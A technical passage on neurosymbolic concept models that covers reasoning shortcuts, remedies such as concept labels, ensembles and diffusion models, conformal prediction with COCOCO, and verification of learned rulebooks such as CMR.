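A direct remedy is to label the concepts in some images and add a term to the loss that penalises wrong concepts on those images. In the 2023 experiments on real driving scenes, this raised DeepProbLog's concept F1 from 39.4 to 60.5, about the level of a network trained on concept labels alone, while its score on the actions fell from 71.4 to 68.2. The quality of the labels limits how well this works. For left turns, annotators had marked the relevant concepts as absent in many images where they were present, and the model continued to merge those concepts.

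A few concept labels may help little on their own. In the 2023 even-odd experiments, DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks still had digit scores below 1 out of 100 when given labels for some concepts. An entropy penalty, which encourages a model to use all concept values about equally often, did not help DeepProbLog by itself. Combining the labels with the penalty raised the score to 88.0 for DeepProbLog and 98.6 for Logic Tensor Networks, but only to 41.5 for the semantic loss.

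More recent work reduces the number of labels by giving the network other things to learn from. Tiwari, Schwalbe and Finzel (2026), in *Weakly supervised concept Bottleneck Learning*, describe a system that divides a scene into objects, predicts each object's properties separately, and also learns to reconstruct the image. They tested it on CLEVR, a set of 70,000 computer-generated training scenes of simple objects, using a pre-trained image network:

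| Share of images with concept labels | Accuracy, colour | Average accuracy, four properties |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (700 images) | 36.7% | 77.1% |
| 5% (3,500 images) | 75.4% | 91.3% |
| 15% (10,500 images) | 84.6% | 93.8% |

Most of the gain comes by 5%. Colour is harder than the average suggests, so an auditor who cares about red lights would want to check the colour column. The approach also did less well on photographs of skin lesions, where average accuracy rose only from 68.0% to 73.4% between 1% and 15%.

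Tiwari and colleagues then tested whether the concepts still work when the data change. In CLEVR-Hans3, certain properties occur together in the training images but not in the test images. An ordinary image network's accuracy fell from 100% to 70.3% on the test images. When the concept extractor was trained with 5% of the concept labels and a separate program learned rules from the concepts, accuracy fell only from 98.2% to 97.0%. With 1% of the labels, test accuracy averaged about 71% and varied widely between runs. The rules weren't used to train the extractor here, so the good concepts came from the labels and the reconstruction.

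### Labels from vision-language models

Using a vision-language model instead of human annotators makes it affordable to label every training image, but the labels can be noisy, as 2025 research cited by Marconato and colleagues confirms.

The harm this does depends on the kind of error. If the labelling model misses 10% of pedestrians at random, a large training set can largely compensate. If it misses most pedestrians at night, the extractor will learn to miss them too, and more labels of the same kind won't help. A test set labelled by the same model would hide the fault, because the extractor and the labels would make the same mistakes. People should therefore label the test images. This needn't take many images. With 200 chosen at random and a true error rate of 10%, the estimated error rate will usually be within about four percentage points of the true one. For rare conditions, such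 as pedestrians at night, the sample has to include enough images of that condition.

### Prototypes

A prototype is a typical example of a concept, expressed in the network's own internal terms. The network turns each picture $x$ into a list of numbers $h(x)$, and the prototype $\mu_c$ is the average of these lists over a few labelled examples of concept value $c$. The model then classifies a new picture by its distance $d$ from each prototype:

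$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{e^{-d(h(x),\, \mu_c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{-d(h(x),\, \mu_{c'})}}.$$

If "4" and "9" are the only options, a picture at distance 1 from the prototype for "4" and distance 3 from the prototype for "9" has a 0.88 probability of being a 4. Training also requires the network to correctly classify examples that a person has labelled, which ties each concept's name to those examples.

Marconato and colleagues report a proof that one labelled example per concept value can rule out as many shortcuts as full labelling does, if the pictures of each value form a separate cluster. Handwritten digits come close to meeting this condition, but road scenes do not, since a pedestrian may be small, half hidden, or next to a red light. In their comparison, both prototypes and ordinary concept labels prevented all shortcuts on the digit and shape tasks, but neither prevented all of them on the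 real driving scenes.

### Several tasks at once, and one object at a time

Training on a second task can supply the missing information without concept labels. In a 2023 experiment with a few selected digit pairs, DeepProbLog's digit F1 was 0.0 when it trained on sums and 37.6 when it trained on products. Training on both raised it to 99.8, and also raised the scores of the semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks to 99.8 and 98.3, respectively.

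A second task helps only if the model must tell the confused concepts apart to get it right. Marconato and colleagues give an example with two training pairs, (4, 5) and (3, 2), where the model predicts the sum and whether the first digit is larger. A model that reads 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 4 and 2 as 1 still gets both answers right for both pairs. Each new task also needs its own answer labels, and a useful second task may not exist. For driving, it would have to be a decision in which pedestrians and red lights have different consequences, as they do for the ambulance.

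Processing each object separately stops a model from attributing one object's properties to another. It removed every shortcut in the earlier experiment on ordinary addition, and it needs no labels when the pictures are already separate. In a street scene, the designer first needs boxes around the objects, either from annotators or an imperfect detector. Separation also doesn't prevent confusion within an object. Bortolotti and colleagues note that if some combinations of colour and shape never occur in training, a model can mistake blue cones for red pyramids even when it processes each object separately.

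A less demanding option is to make the network reconstruct its input from its concepts. This discourages merging, because a network can't redraw both a 2 and a 4 from the single label "3". It doesn't prevent swaps, since a network can learn to draw a 4 whenever the label is "9". Reconstruction should therefore help more on MNIST-Half, where all the shortcuts among the digits 0 to 4 merge values, than on even-odd addition. In the 2023 even-odd experiments, all three methods had digit scores of 0.1 or less when reconstruction was added.

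### Why independent predictions cannot express the ambiguity

When no affordable remedy removes a shortcut, a model could at least signal that it may have confused two concepts. For an image with a pedestrian and a "stop" label, the honest output would be a probability of one half for "pedestrian only" and one half for "red light only". Most neurosymbolic models can't produce this output, because they predict each concept independently. To give each hazard a probability of 0.5, they have to spread it over all four combinations:

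| Concept vector | Intended probability | Under independence |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian only | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Red light only | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Both | 0 | 0.25 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.25 |

The quarter on "neither" contradicts "stop", which is why training pushes such a model towards certainty about one hazard or the other.

van Krieken and colleagues prove that this is the normal situation. An independent model can be unsure without risking a wrong answer only if some concepts are fixed, the rest are free to take any values, and the fixed ones guarantee the answer on their own. It can be certain of a pedestrian and unsure about the red light, for example, because "pedestrian" already implies "stop". It can't be unsure which of the two is there.

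According to van Krieken and colleagues, Faronius and Dos Martires objected that independence causes no trouble in typical tasks. Van Krieken and colleagues reply that the objection rests on a test task without shortcuts, in which the answer is 0 only if both pictures show a 1. The examples with answer 0 teach the network to recognise ones, and it can then work out the zeros from the mixed pairs. This leaves nothing to be unsure about, so an independent model does well.

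In the experiment with zeros and ones, where a shortcut exists, the independent models averaged 45.0% digit accuracy, but no single model was near that figure. Nine of the 20 read almost every digit correctly, and 11 read almost every digit wrongly with the same confidence, so the average calibration error was 55.0%. The error fell to 10.2% with a network that predicts the second digit based on the first and was trained to spread its probability evenly over all pairs that fit the answer. This network still got about half the digits wrong, but its confidence reflected its accuracy.

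### Ensembles that disagree where the rules are ambiguous

Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024), in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts*, get around the limitation by combining several extractors. Each one predicts its concepts independently, but an extra loss term pushes them to find different mappings that all give correct answers. The model then averages their predictions,

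$$p(c \mid x) = \sum_{i} \lambda_i\, p_i(c \mid x),$$

where the weights $\lambda_i$ add up to 1. Suppose that one extractor reports every hazard as a red light and another reports every hazard as a pedestrian. For an image with one hazard, their average gives one half to "red light only", one half to "pedestrian only" and nothing to "neither", and "stop" stays certain. The program has to average whole concept vectors. If it averaged the probability of each concept first and then multiplied, the quarter on "neither" would return.

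The extractors should agree on any concept that the rules and data determine, so low confidence marks the ambiguous ones. In the team's illustration, the model remains confident about green lights, which requires rules that use them, as the full driving task has. Under the small driving rule, which doesn't include green lights, a good ensemble should be unsure about them too.

The benefit is clearest when the rules change. If a pedestrian steps in front of the emergency ambulance, an extractor that has swapped pedestrians and red lights outputs "go" with near certainty. The ensemble assigns the pedestrian a probability of one half, which is enough for a cautious system to brake or call for help. The system will also do this at red lights, because the ensemble still can't distinguish them from pedestrians.

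In their 2026 overview, Marconato and colleagues report that BEARS makes concept confidence more informative than other uncertainty estimation methods do, and that five to ten extractors are enough. Training time and memory grow with each extractor. The method also depends on the extractors learning different shortcuts, because if they all learn the same one, the ensemble will assign high confidence to the wrong concepts.

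### Diffusion models that fill in concepts step by step

van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models*, use a single extractor that doesn't predict all its concepts at once. It starts with every concept hidden and reveals them over several steps, taking account of those it has already revealed. For the road image, it might first draw "pedestrian", with a probability of one half for yes. If the draw is yes, the next step gives the red light a probability of 0, and if it is no, a probability of 1. Repeated runs then return each hazard alone about half the time and never "neither".

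Concepts revealed in the same step are still independent of each other, so the designer can reuse the compiled circuits that make the logic fast. But if a run revealed both hazards in one step, "neither" would become possible again.

The training data has no labels for the true concepts, so the model first proposes a concept vector that fits the known answer. A program then hides a random part of that vector. The first part of the loss rewards the model for restoring the hidden concepts, the second for giving the right answer from the visible ones, and the third for varying its proposals. Without the third part, the model could propose "red light only" every time. Finding proposals that fit the answer is NP-hard in general, but a compact circuit that represents the rules makes it manageable.

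The team reports the best accuracy among neurosymbolic models on its benchmarks, which include rule-based driving and a route-planning task where the concepts are the costs of crossing each square of a map. According to the 2026 overview, the diffusion model matches or beats BEARS on calibration and on concept accuracy in unfamiliar conditions, and the designer doesn't have to choose the number of extractors.

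Training a model to be uncertain can also make it too uncertain. In the task without shortcuts, the network that predicts one digit given the other read 99.9% of digits correctly with the ordinary loss. When van Krieken and colleagues trained it to spread its probability evenly over every digit pair that fits the answer, accuracy fell to 88.8% and calibration error rose from 0.1% to 15.0%. That training target considers each example separately, so it assigns probability to pairs that other examples rule out. BEARS avoids this in principle, because each of its extractors has to fit the whole training set.

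Marconato and colleagues also used the ensemble's uncertainty to choose which concepts people should label next. This worked better than using the uncertainty of an ordinary neurosymbolic model. An ordinary model that has swapped pedestrians and red lights assigns high confidence to both, so its uncertainty gives no reason to label either.

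## Measuring consistency, set size and coverage together

BEARS and the diffusion model make confidence a better guide to accuracy, but their users still have to interpret probabilities. Conformal prediction works with any trained classifier and instead returns a set of possible labels, designed to include the correct one in a chosen share of cases, such as 90%. In September 2026, Bortolotti and colleagues combined it with logical rules in a method called COCOCO. It returns a set of concept vectors and a set of answers, and removes any member of either set that is not consistent, under $K$, with at least one member of the other.

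### Conformal prediction

The developer first sets aside some labelled examples that played no part in training. On each of them, a score measures how badly the model did. One simple score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true value. Suppose a digit classifier has these scores on nine calibration pictures, in order:

0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.60, 0.97

If the developer wants the set to contain the true digit 80% of the time, they compute (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8 and take the eighth-lowest score, 0.60, as the threshold. For a new picture, the program returns every digit that scores 0.60 or less. If the classifier gives "4" a probability of 0.55, "9" 0.41 and "7" 0.04, their scores are 0.45, 0.59 and 0.96, so the set is {4, 9}.

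This works because the new picture is another draw from the same source, so the score of its true digit is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. In eight of those places, the score is no higher than the threshold, so the set contains the true digit.

In general, let $s(x, y)$ be the score of candidate $y$ for input $x$, let $n$ be the number of calibration examples, and let $\alpha$ be the error rate that the developer accepts. The threshold $q$ is the calibration score with rank $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up, and the set is

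$$\Upsilon_\alpha(x) = \{\,y : s(x, y) \le q\,\}, \qquad \Pr\big(y^* \in \Upsilon_\alpha(x)\big) \ge 1 - \alpha,$$

where $y^*$ is the true value. As *Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2025) states, this guarantee holds for any score and any distribution of the data, as long as the examples are exchangeable. That means every ordering of the calibration examples and the new one is equally probable.

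A bad model therefore produces large sets rather than low coverage. Ledaguenel, Hudelot and Khouadjia (2024) point out in *Neurosymbolic Conformal Classification* that with random scores, a 90% coverage target produces sets that contain 90% of all possible values on average, or nine of the ten digits.

A higher target also makes the sets larger. At 90%, the threshold in the example is the ninth score, 0.97, and the set grows to {4, 7, 9}. At 95%, the threshold would be the tenth-lowest of nine scores, which doesn't exist, so the program has to return all ten digits. A set can also be empty. With the threshold at 0.60, a picture whose three most probable digits have probabilities of 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32 gets no digits.

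For a concept model, the calibration step can expose errors that a consistency check misses. The driving model that has swapped pedestrians and red lights, and is 99% confident in both, always gives explanations that satisfy $K$. But on a calibration image that contains only a pedestrian, the true value of "pedestrian" has a score of 0.99. If there are enough such images, the threshold rises to 0.99, and the model's sets then include both "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian". The user learns from the calibration labels, not from the logic, that the model can't be trusted on this concept.

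### The three measures

Coverage is the share of test inputs whose set contains the true value. For concepts, this means the whole vector, so a set in which every vector has one wrong concept counts as a miss. Size is the average number of members. Consistency extends the earlier test against $K$ from single predictions to sets. If $\Gamma(x)$ is the set of concept vectors and $\Upsilon(x)$ the set of answers, the consistency of the concepts is the average over test inputs of

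$$\frac{1}{\max(1, |\Gamma(x)|)} \sum_{c \in \Gamma(x)} \mathbb{1}\{\text{under } K,\ c \text{ leads to an answer in } \Upsilon(x)\}.$$

Each measure is easy to optimise at the expense of another. A model that always lists every concept vector and every answer has perfect coverage and perfect consistency, but its sets are too large to be useful. A model that returns one consistent guess has a set size of 1 and perfect consistency, even if the guess is often wrong.

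Research on rule learning uses these words differently. There, the coverage of a rule is the share of cases to which it applies, and a concise explanation is one with few conditions. If 5% of images contain a pedestrian, the rule "if there is a pedestrian, stop" has one condition and a coverage of 5%. Neither figure depends on whether the model can recognise pedestrians.

### Filtering out what the rules forbid

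The earlier method of Ledaguenel and colleagues applies to tasks where the rules restrict the outputs themselves. Take the traffic light from before, with probabilities of 0.9 for red and 0.6 for green and a rule that excludes both at once. Before the rule applies, the four combinations have these probabilities:

| Output | Probability | After conditioning on the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Red and green | 0.54 | 0 |
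| Red only | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| Green only | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Neither | 0.04 | 0.09 |

If calibration admits every output with a probability of at least 0.30, the set contains "red and green" and "red only". Filtering deletes the first because it breaks the rule. This doesn't reduce coverage as long as every true label obeys the rule, because filtering then never deletes a true label. It also takes little compute, because the time needed to check an output is proportional to the length of the formula.

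The second option, conditioning, rescales the probabilities as DeepProbLog does, giving the values in the last column, and computes all the scores from them. Ledaguenel and colleagues recommend it for models trained with this rescaling, because the raw probabilities of such models are often uninformative. Conditioning is fast only if the program compiles the formula into a compact circuit.

Both options produce a single set. For a concept model, Bortolotti and colleagues take this approach to mean a set of answers alongside the single most probable concept vector, so the user has a guarantee for the answer but not for the concepts that explain it.

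### How COCOCO revises two sets

COCOCO first builds the two sets separately. The answer set comes from ordinary conformal prediction on the model's answers, with an accepted error rate of $\alpha$. The concept set, with an accepted error rate of $\beta$, is harder to build because few datasets have labels for whole concept vectors, so COCOCO calibrates each concept on its own and combines the results. If the first digit may be 4 or 6 and the second can only be 5, the concept set is {(4, 5), (6, 5)}.

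Errors add up across concepts, so to keep the total at $\beta$, each of $k$ concepts may have an error rate of only $\beta/k$ (Bonferroni's correction). With 20 concepts and $\beta = 0.1$, that is 0.5% per concept. By the rank formula, calibration then needs at least 199 labelled examples per concept. With fewer, the program has to return every possible value of that concept.

Next comes the revision. A concept vector stays if its answer under $K$ is in the answer set, and an answer stays if at least one vector in the concept set leads to it:

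$$\Gamma^{\text{rev}} = \{c \in \Gamma_\beta : c \text{ leads to some } y \in \Upsilon_\alpha\}, \qquad \Upsilon^{\text{rev}} = \{y \in \Upsilon_\alpha : \text{some } c \in \Gamma_\beta \text{ leads to } y\}.$$

Suppose the concept set is {(4, 5), (6, 5)} and the set of sums is {9, 10}. The pair (4, 5) stays because it adds up to 9, which is in the set of sums. The pair (6, 5) is removed because it adds up to 11, which is not. The sum 10 is also removed because neither pair adds up to it. This leaves {(4, 5)} and {9}.

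A single pass is enough, because a vector survives only if its answer is in the answer set, and the vector itself then supports that answer, so both stay. Bortolotti and colleagues also prove that the result is the largest pair of sets, within the original two, in which every vector has an answer and every answer has a vector, so the revision removes only what it has to. A smaller consistent pair often exists, such as one vector with its answer, but choosing it would reduce coverage.

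The two sets can also have nothing in common. If the concept set were {(4, 5)} and the answer set {10}, both would end up empty, which can be informative. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) describes a system without logical rules that scores each class by the distance between the predicted concepts and a typical example of the class. An empty set there means the input is unlike every class, and the system in effect rejects it. In COCOCO, an empty set can also mean that the concepts and the answer contradict each other. A person should review the case in either situation.

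Empty sets appear in the experiments. Before COCOCO, Logic Tensor Networks classified 97% of the pairs correctly on ordinary digit addition, above the 90% target. After COCOCO, average size and coverage were both 0.90, so about a tenth of the sets must have been empty. The formula above gives an empty set a consistency of 0, but the reported consistency is 1.00, so the reported figure evidently treats empty sets as consistent.

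### Results on chest X-rays

Bortolotti and colleagues tested COCOCO with DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks on eight data sets. Four involve handwritten digits, two contain photographs, and the other two contain chest X-rays and restaurant reviews. They used a fifth of each test set for calibration and the rest for measurement, set the target coverage to 0.9 for both concepts and answers, and averaged the results over ten runs with different random seeds.

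The X-ray task has four yes-or-no findings (fracture, collapsed lung, airspace opacity, and nodule or mass), so there are 16 possible concept vectors. The answer is a severity level, from "healthy" to "red", determined by how many findings are present. The team devised this rule for the experiment, and it is not a clinical scale, since a fracture counts as much as a collapsed lung.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Neurosymbolic Programs via Compositional Conformal Prediction* (Ramalingam, Park and Bastani, 2024) presents the main competing method, a framework that passes prediction sets through a program that answers queries about images. Bortolotti and colleagues adapt it to concept models under the name RPB, as a revision that cuts the answer set but leaves the concept set unchanged. They also test simpler strategies that calibrate only the concepts or only the answers, including abduction,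 which lists every concept vector that leads to an answer in the answer set, and deduction, which lists every answer that follows from the concept set.

These are the results for DeepProbLog, trained with concept labels:

| Strategy | Consistency of concepts | Concept vectors | Concept coverage | Answers | Answer coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DeepProbLog | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
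| Answer set only | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 1.63 | 0.89 |
| Answer set, then abduction | 1.00 | 4.96 | 0.89 | 1.63 | 0.89 |
| Concept set, then deduction | 1.00 | 5.30 | 0.91 | 3.19 | 0.98 |
| RPB | 0.55 | 5.30 | 0.91 | 1.60 | 0.88 |
| COCOCO | 1.00 | 2.90 | 0.83 | 1.60 | 0.88 |

Plain DeepProbLog is consistent on every X-ray, but on 53% of them it gets at least one of the four findings wrong.

RPB's concept sets usually contain the true vector, but on average only 55% of the listed vectors lead to one of the listed severities. A doctor would have to work out which combinations of findings go with which severity. COCOCO removes the mismatched vectors and nearly halves the list.

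The revision also lowers coverage from 0.91 to 0.83. For the 8% of X-rays that lost coverage, the concept set had contained the true vector, but the answer set did not contain that vector's severity, so the revision removed the vector.

Part of the reduction in size therefore comes from accepting more misses, and the table doesn't compare the methods at equal coverage. Abduction alone reaches 0.89 coverage with 4.96 vectors, and a variant of COCOCO described below reaches the same coverage with 3.57. The gain therefore seems real, but smaller than the drop from 5.30 to 2.90.

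The thresholds are also calibrated on little data, a fifth of the 876 test X-rays, or about 175. With an error rate of 2.5% per finding, each threshold is the fourth-highest of 175 scores, so a few unusual X-rays can move it a lot.

### When the answer does all the work

On three other tasks, DeepProbLog gave the following results. It had concept labels in training for the photographs and the reviews but not for the digits:

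| Task | Possible vectors | Plain coverage | RPB: size | RPB: coverage | COCOCO: size | COCOCO: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of ten classes | 128 | 0.43 | 6.33 | 0.92 | 5.85 | 0.84 |
| Restaurant reviews | 1,024 | 0.18 | 75.06 | 0.90 | 53.49 | 0.83 |
| Even-odd addition | 100 | 0.13 | 100.00 | 1.00 | 12.13 | 0.90 |

Even-odd addition, where models typically get the sums right while misidentifying the digits, shows by far the largest reduction. During calibration, DeepProbLog gave the true digits so little probability that all 100 possible pairs passed the threshold and entered the set, a clear sign that something is wrong with the concepts.

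COCOCO then cuts the list to 12.13 pairs, the same number that abduction gives alone. The concept set excluded nothing, so every exclusion came from the answer set and the rule of addition.

Logic Tensor Networks show this even more clearly. Their answer set contained a single sum, and COCOCO left an average of 8.05 digit pairs. The sums in this task are 6, 10 and 12, which have seven, nine and seven possible pairs, and the sum is 10 about half the time, so arithmetic alone gives an average of 8. Someone who knew the sum could have written the same list without seeing the pictures. The list's coverage is 0.94, although the network's best guess at the two digits was almost never right.

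An auditor should ask for the concept set before the revision as well as after it. The set before revision shows how well the network recognises the concepts. If abduction from the answers alone gives the same final set, the network's concepts have contributed nothing to it.

The revision also depends on the answer set being small. With Logic Tensor Networks on the X-rays, the original answer set contained all five severities for almost every image, so the revision shrank the concept set only from 6.58 to 6.56 vectors.

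Concept labels shrink the concept set more than the revision does. When DeepProbLog trained on the restaurant reviews without labels, its concept set had 908 of the 1,024 possible vectors, and COCOCO reduced this to 670. With labels, the original set had 75 vectors, about a twelfth as many, and the revision cut it by a factor of 1.4, to 53.

### Choosing the size first

A doctor may prefer a short list, even if its coverage is lower. A variant called COCOCO* lets the user limit the list's length, then finds the lowest error rates that keep the list within that limit.

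Ordinary conformal prediction doesn't permit this, because its guarantee assumes that the developer fixed $\alpha$ before looking at the scores. The variant replaces the ranking with e-values. For each candidate, it compares the score with the average of all $n+1$ scores, including the candidate's own:

$$E(x, y) = \frac{(n+1)\, s(x, y)}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} s(x_i, y_i^*) + s(x, y)}.$$

Here the score is the negative logarithm of the probability. $E$ averages 1 for the true value because the new example is interchangeable with the calibration examples. A quantity that is never negative and averages 1 can be 10 or more at most 10% of the time. Keeping every candidate with $E$ below 10 therefore excludes the true value in at most 10% of cases, and a threshold of $1/\alpha$ gives an error rate of at most $\alpha$.

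To score a whole concept vector, the program averages the e-values of its concepts. This average also has an expected value of at most 1, so the program doesn't need to divide the error rate among the concepts, and the guarantee does not weaken as the number of concepts grows.

On the X-rays, Bortolotti and colleagues limited the average set size to two answers and five concept vectors. The answer sets averaged 1.80 answers with coverage of 0.91, and the concept sets averaged 3.57 vectors with coverage of 0.89. Because the limits apply only to averages, the concept set for a difficult X-ray can still contain more than five vectors.

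The guarantee is also weaker than the measured coverage. The team compares its results with theoretical targets of 0.82 for answers and 0.77 for concepts, but these targets apply to the sets before revision. For the revised sets, the team's theorem guarantees coverage of 1 minus both error rates (0.18 and 0.23), which is 0.59, plus a usually small correction.

### When the rules are incomplete

The photographs test what happens when $K$ can't determine the answer. The concepts are seven attributes, such as wings, wheels and a snout. Of the ten classes, cars and trucks have identical attributes, as do dogs and horses. Even with perfect concepts, the model has to choose between the two classes in a pair. If it always picks the same one, it identifies the right class about 80% of the time.

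The theorem includes this figure as $\delta$, the probability that the true answer follows from the concept set when that set contains the true concepts. The coverage of the revised answers is then at least

$$(1 - \beta)\,\delta - \alpha = 0.9 \times 0.8 - 0.1 = 0.62.$$

The limit falls in a straight line as the rules get worse, so a small gap in $K$ does only limited damage.

The measured coverage of 0.89 is far above 0.62, but it can't be right if the revision worked as defined. The revised answers are a subset of those deduced from the concept set, so their coverage can't exceed that of the deduced answers, which the same experiment reports as only 0.74.

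The likely cause is how ties are treated. If deduction picks a single class from each tied pair, its coverage should be about 0.92 × 0.8 = 0.74, which is the reported figure. The revision seems to have accepted both classes. That is sensible, since the user sees "car or truck" and can decide, but it means the experiment did not test the weaker guarantee.

### Reading the guarantee closely

With targets of 0.9 for both sets, COCOCO guarantees only 0.8 coverage after the revision, even when $K$ is complete. The revision keeps the true concept vector only if it is in the concept set and its answer is in the answer set. Each condition can fail in up to 10% of cases, which leaves $1 - \alpha - \beta = 0.8$. The loss is smaller if both fail on the same inputs, but the correction for this overlap was at most 0.08 across the data sets. The measured 0.83 on the X-rays and reviews is in line with the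 theory. A user who wants a guarantee of 0.9 has to set both error rates to 0.05 and accept larger sets.

Filtering as Ledaguenel and colleagues do avoids this drawback, because it deletes only outputs that the rules forbid, and the true output is never among them if the rules are correct. COCOCO also deletes vectors that $K$ allows but that have no support in a second set, which may be wrong.

The guarantee holds only on average over inputs. If 5% of road images show pedestrians at night, and the sets contain the true concepts in only 10% of these images but in 94% of the others, overall coverage is still about 90%. Calibration can also miss a shortcut that affects a rare concept. In the small driving task, splitting a 10% error rate equally among three concepts allows 3.3% for each. If 2% of images contain a pedestrian and the model misses every one, the errors are within this allowance,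 so the threshold for "pedestrian" need not change and the sets can still exclude every pedestrian. Measuring coverage separately for each important condition would reveal these failures.

Calibration also requires concept labels, which neurosymbolic models were supposed not to need. COCOCO needs labels for each concept, though labels for different concepts can come from different images. An auditor who has these labels can also compare predicted and true concepts directly, which shows which concepts the model has swapped instead of only making the sets larger in response.

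The new data have to resemble the calibration data. If a developer calibrates on daytime scenes, the 90% coverage guarantee does not apply at night. Kang, Gürel and colleagues (2024) warn that even small deliberate changes to an input can break exchangeability and reduce coverage. They designed COLEP, which combines learning and reasoning, to withstand such changes. Mild violations of exchangeability may barely affect coverage. When Bortolotti and colleagues calibrated COCOCO* on X-rays that had already influenced the choice of model, coverage stayed at 0.91 for answers and 0.89 for concepts.

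The extra computation added at most 50% to the plain model's running time, but the number of combined concept vectors grows exponentially with the number of concepts. Bortolotti and colleagues say this growth becomes a bottleneck on the full driving task, BDD-OIA.

### Reading a long list

A doctor can take in three combinations of findings, but the 53 vectors for a restaurant review, each with five values, are much harder to take in. Before the revision, the concept set contains every combination of the values allowed for each concept, so a short summary such as "food positive or neutral, noise unknown" describes it completely. The revision removes some of these combinations, so the summary is no longer exact.

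A person can also shorten the list by answering a question. *Active Learning for Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (Barnaby, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that uses this method to work out which program a user wants from examples. For example, the user wants to count the amounts above 5 dollars in a handwritten ledger. Conformal prediction gives the possible values of the four digits as {3}, {0, 8}, {6, 9} and {7}, so the count is 2 or 3. If the user says the correct count is 2, the second digit has to be 0, because an 8 would make the count 3. A system that had read the digit only as 8 would have computed 3 and rejected the right program.

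The tool can also ask the user to label a digit. It chooses the question whose least helpful answer would eliminate the most candidate programs. In this example, any label for the second digit rules out at least one of the four candidates, whereas a label of 9 for the third digit rules out none. On 112 tasks involving images, the tool found the intended program 98% of the time, after an average of 4.9 rounds of questions. Earlier techniques, which rely on single predictions, found it at most 65% of the time.

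The same approach would suit a long list of concept vectors. If the service is positive in half of the 53 vectors for a review and negative in the other half, a person could rule out half the list by checking the text once.

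## Proving properties of the rules and of the whole model

A proof shows that a property holds for every input in a stated range, whereas conformal prediction allows a chosen share of failures. How hard a proof is depends on which part of the model it covers. Twelve yes-or-no concepts have only 4,096 combinations, so a program can check what the rules do with each one, but it can't check every input to the network that reads the image, because there are infinitely many.

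### A fixed list of learned rules

Proofs about the rules are most useful when a model learns its own, because a designer who wrote $K$ already knows what rules it contains. *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning* (Debot, Barbiero and colleagues, 2024) describes such a model, the Concept-based Memory Reasoner (CMR). It learns a short list of rules for each class, called a rulebook, from examples with concept labels. Each rule requires some concepts to be present and others to be absent, and ignores the rest.

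For each input, one network predicts the concepts and another, the selector, picks a rule. The program then evaluates that rule on the predicted concepts, and the answer is yes if every condition holds. If $R_j(c)$ means that the concepts $c$ meet all the conditions of rule $j$, and $s$ is the number of the selected rule, the whole procedure for a class $y$ with $n$ rules is

$$y \Leftrightarrow \bigvee_{j=1}^{n} \big( (s = j) \land R_j(c) \big).$$

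The selector is an ordinary neural network, and nobody can predict its choice for every image, so a proof has to hold whichever rule it picks. Suppose a driving model has two rules for "go", and both include "no pedestrian". If the model predicts a pedestrian, neither rule can return "go", so the property "if there is a pedestrian, never go" holds for all inputs.

The opposite kind of property, that the model must take an action, is harder to prove. Suppose the model instead has two sensible rules for "stop", one requiring a pedestrian and the other a red light. The selector may pick the red-light rule for a scene with only a pedestrian. That rule is false here, so the model does not stop. To guarantee "if there is a pedestrian, stop", every rule for "stop" would have to be true whenever there is a pedestrian. A designer who wants safety proofs from CMR should therefore let it learn rules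 for the dangerous action and prove when that action can't occur.

### A proof about bald people

Debot and colleagues tested this on CelebA, a dataset of more than 200,000 celebrity photographs. Using 12 concepts, they report verifying that the model never gives a bald person the label "wavy hair". Two of the three rules for wavy hair include "not bald". The third requires all 12 concepts at once, including "bald", "blond hair" and "brown hair". Debot and colleagues treat it as always false because nobody is both bald and blond.

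The concept network predicts each concept separately, however, so nothing in the model prevents it from marking both as present. If it marks all 12 concepts as present and the selector picks this rule, the model labels a bald person as wavy-haired. This is the only one of the 4,096 concept vectors that breaks the property, and it will probably never occur. But the proof still depends on the assumption that the network never marks both as present, and an auditor should see that assumption listed. A correction layer such as PiShield could enforce it.

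The same rulebook has a more serious problem. Of the three rules for "male", one again requires all 12 concepts, and the other two include "not bald". By the same argument, the model never classifies a person as male if it recognises them as bald. Since most bald people are men, this is clearly a fault. Because baldness is rare, the fault would barely lower overall accuracy, but anyone can find it by reading the three rules, without test images.

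*Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* (Debot, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) presents a successor model that reduces the need for such assumptions by using rules to define some concepts in terms of others. If every rule for "white wings" includes "no black wings", a program can prove that the model never predicts both. The neural network still predicts the lowest-level concepts directly, so the rules can't guarantee anything about those.

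### When the rulebook guarantees nothing

CMR can learn a rule with no conditions, which is always true. Its rulebook for restaurant reviews has one such empty rule for "positive" and another for "negative". The rulebook also has rules for both classes that can never be true if the concepts are sensible, because they require the food to be good, bad and unknown at once. The selector can therefore give either answer whatever the concepts are, by choosing the empty rule for one class and an impossible rule for the other. This makes it impossible to prove that the model will never classify a review that praises everything as "negative".

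Debot and colleagues prove that three rules are enough to imitate any yes-or-no classifier: one with no conditions, one that requires every concept to be present, and one that requires every concept to be absent. They present this as a strength, since the model can stay accurate even when the concepts leave out something important. They also acknowledge that the selector's choice of rule then determines the answer. To discourage this, training favours rules that resemble the typical examples of a class, but the reviews show that this doesn't always work.

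### A new rule for every input

*Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Deep Concept Reasoner (DCR) a year before CMR. DCR generates a new rule for each input instead of using a rulebook. Each concept has a degree of truth and an embedding, a list of numbers that can hold more information about the input. For each class, one small network uses the embedding to determine whether the concept matters, and another determines whether it should be present or absent.

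For a picture of a banana, DCR might produce the rule "banana if yellow and not round", leaving out "soft" as irrelevant. It then evaluates the rule using only the concepts' degrees of truth, so a person can follow this last step exactly.

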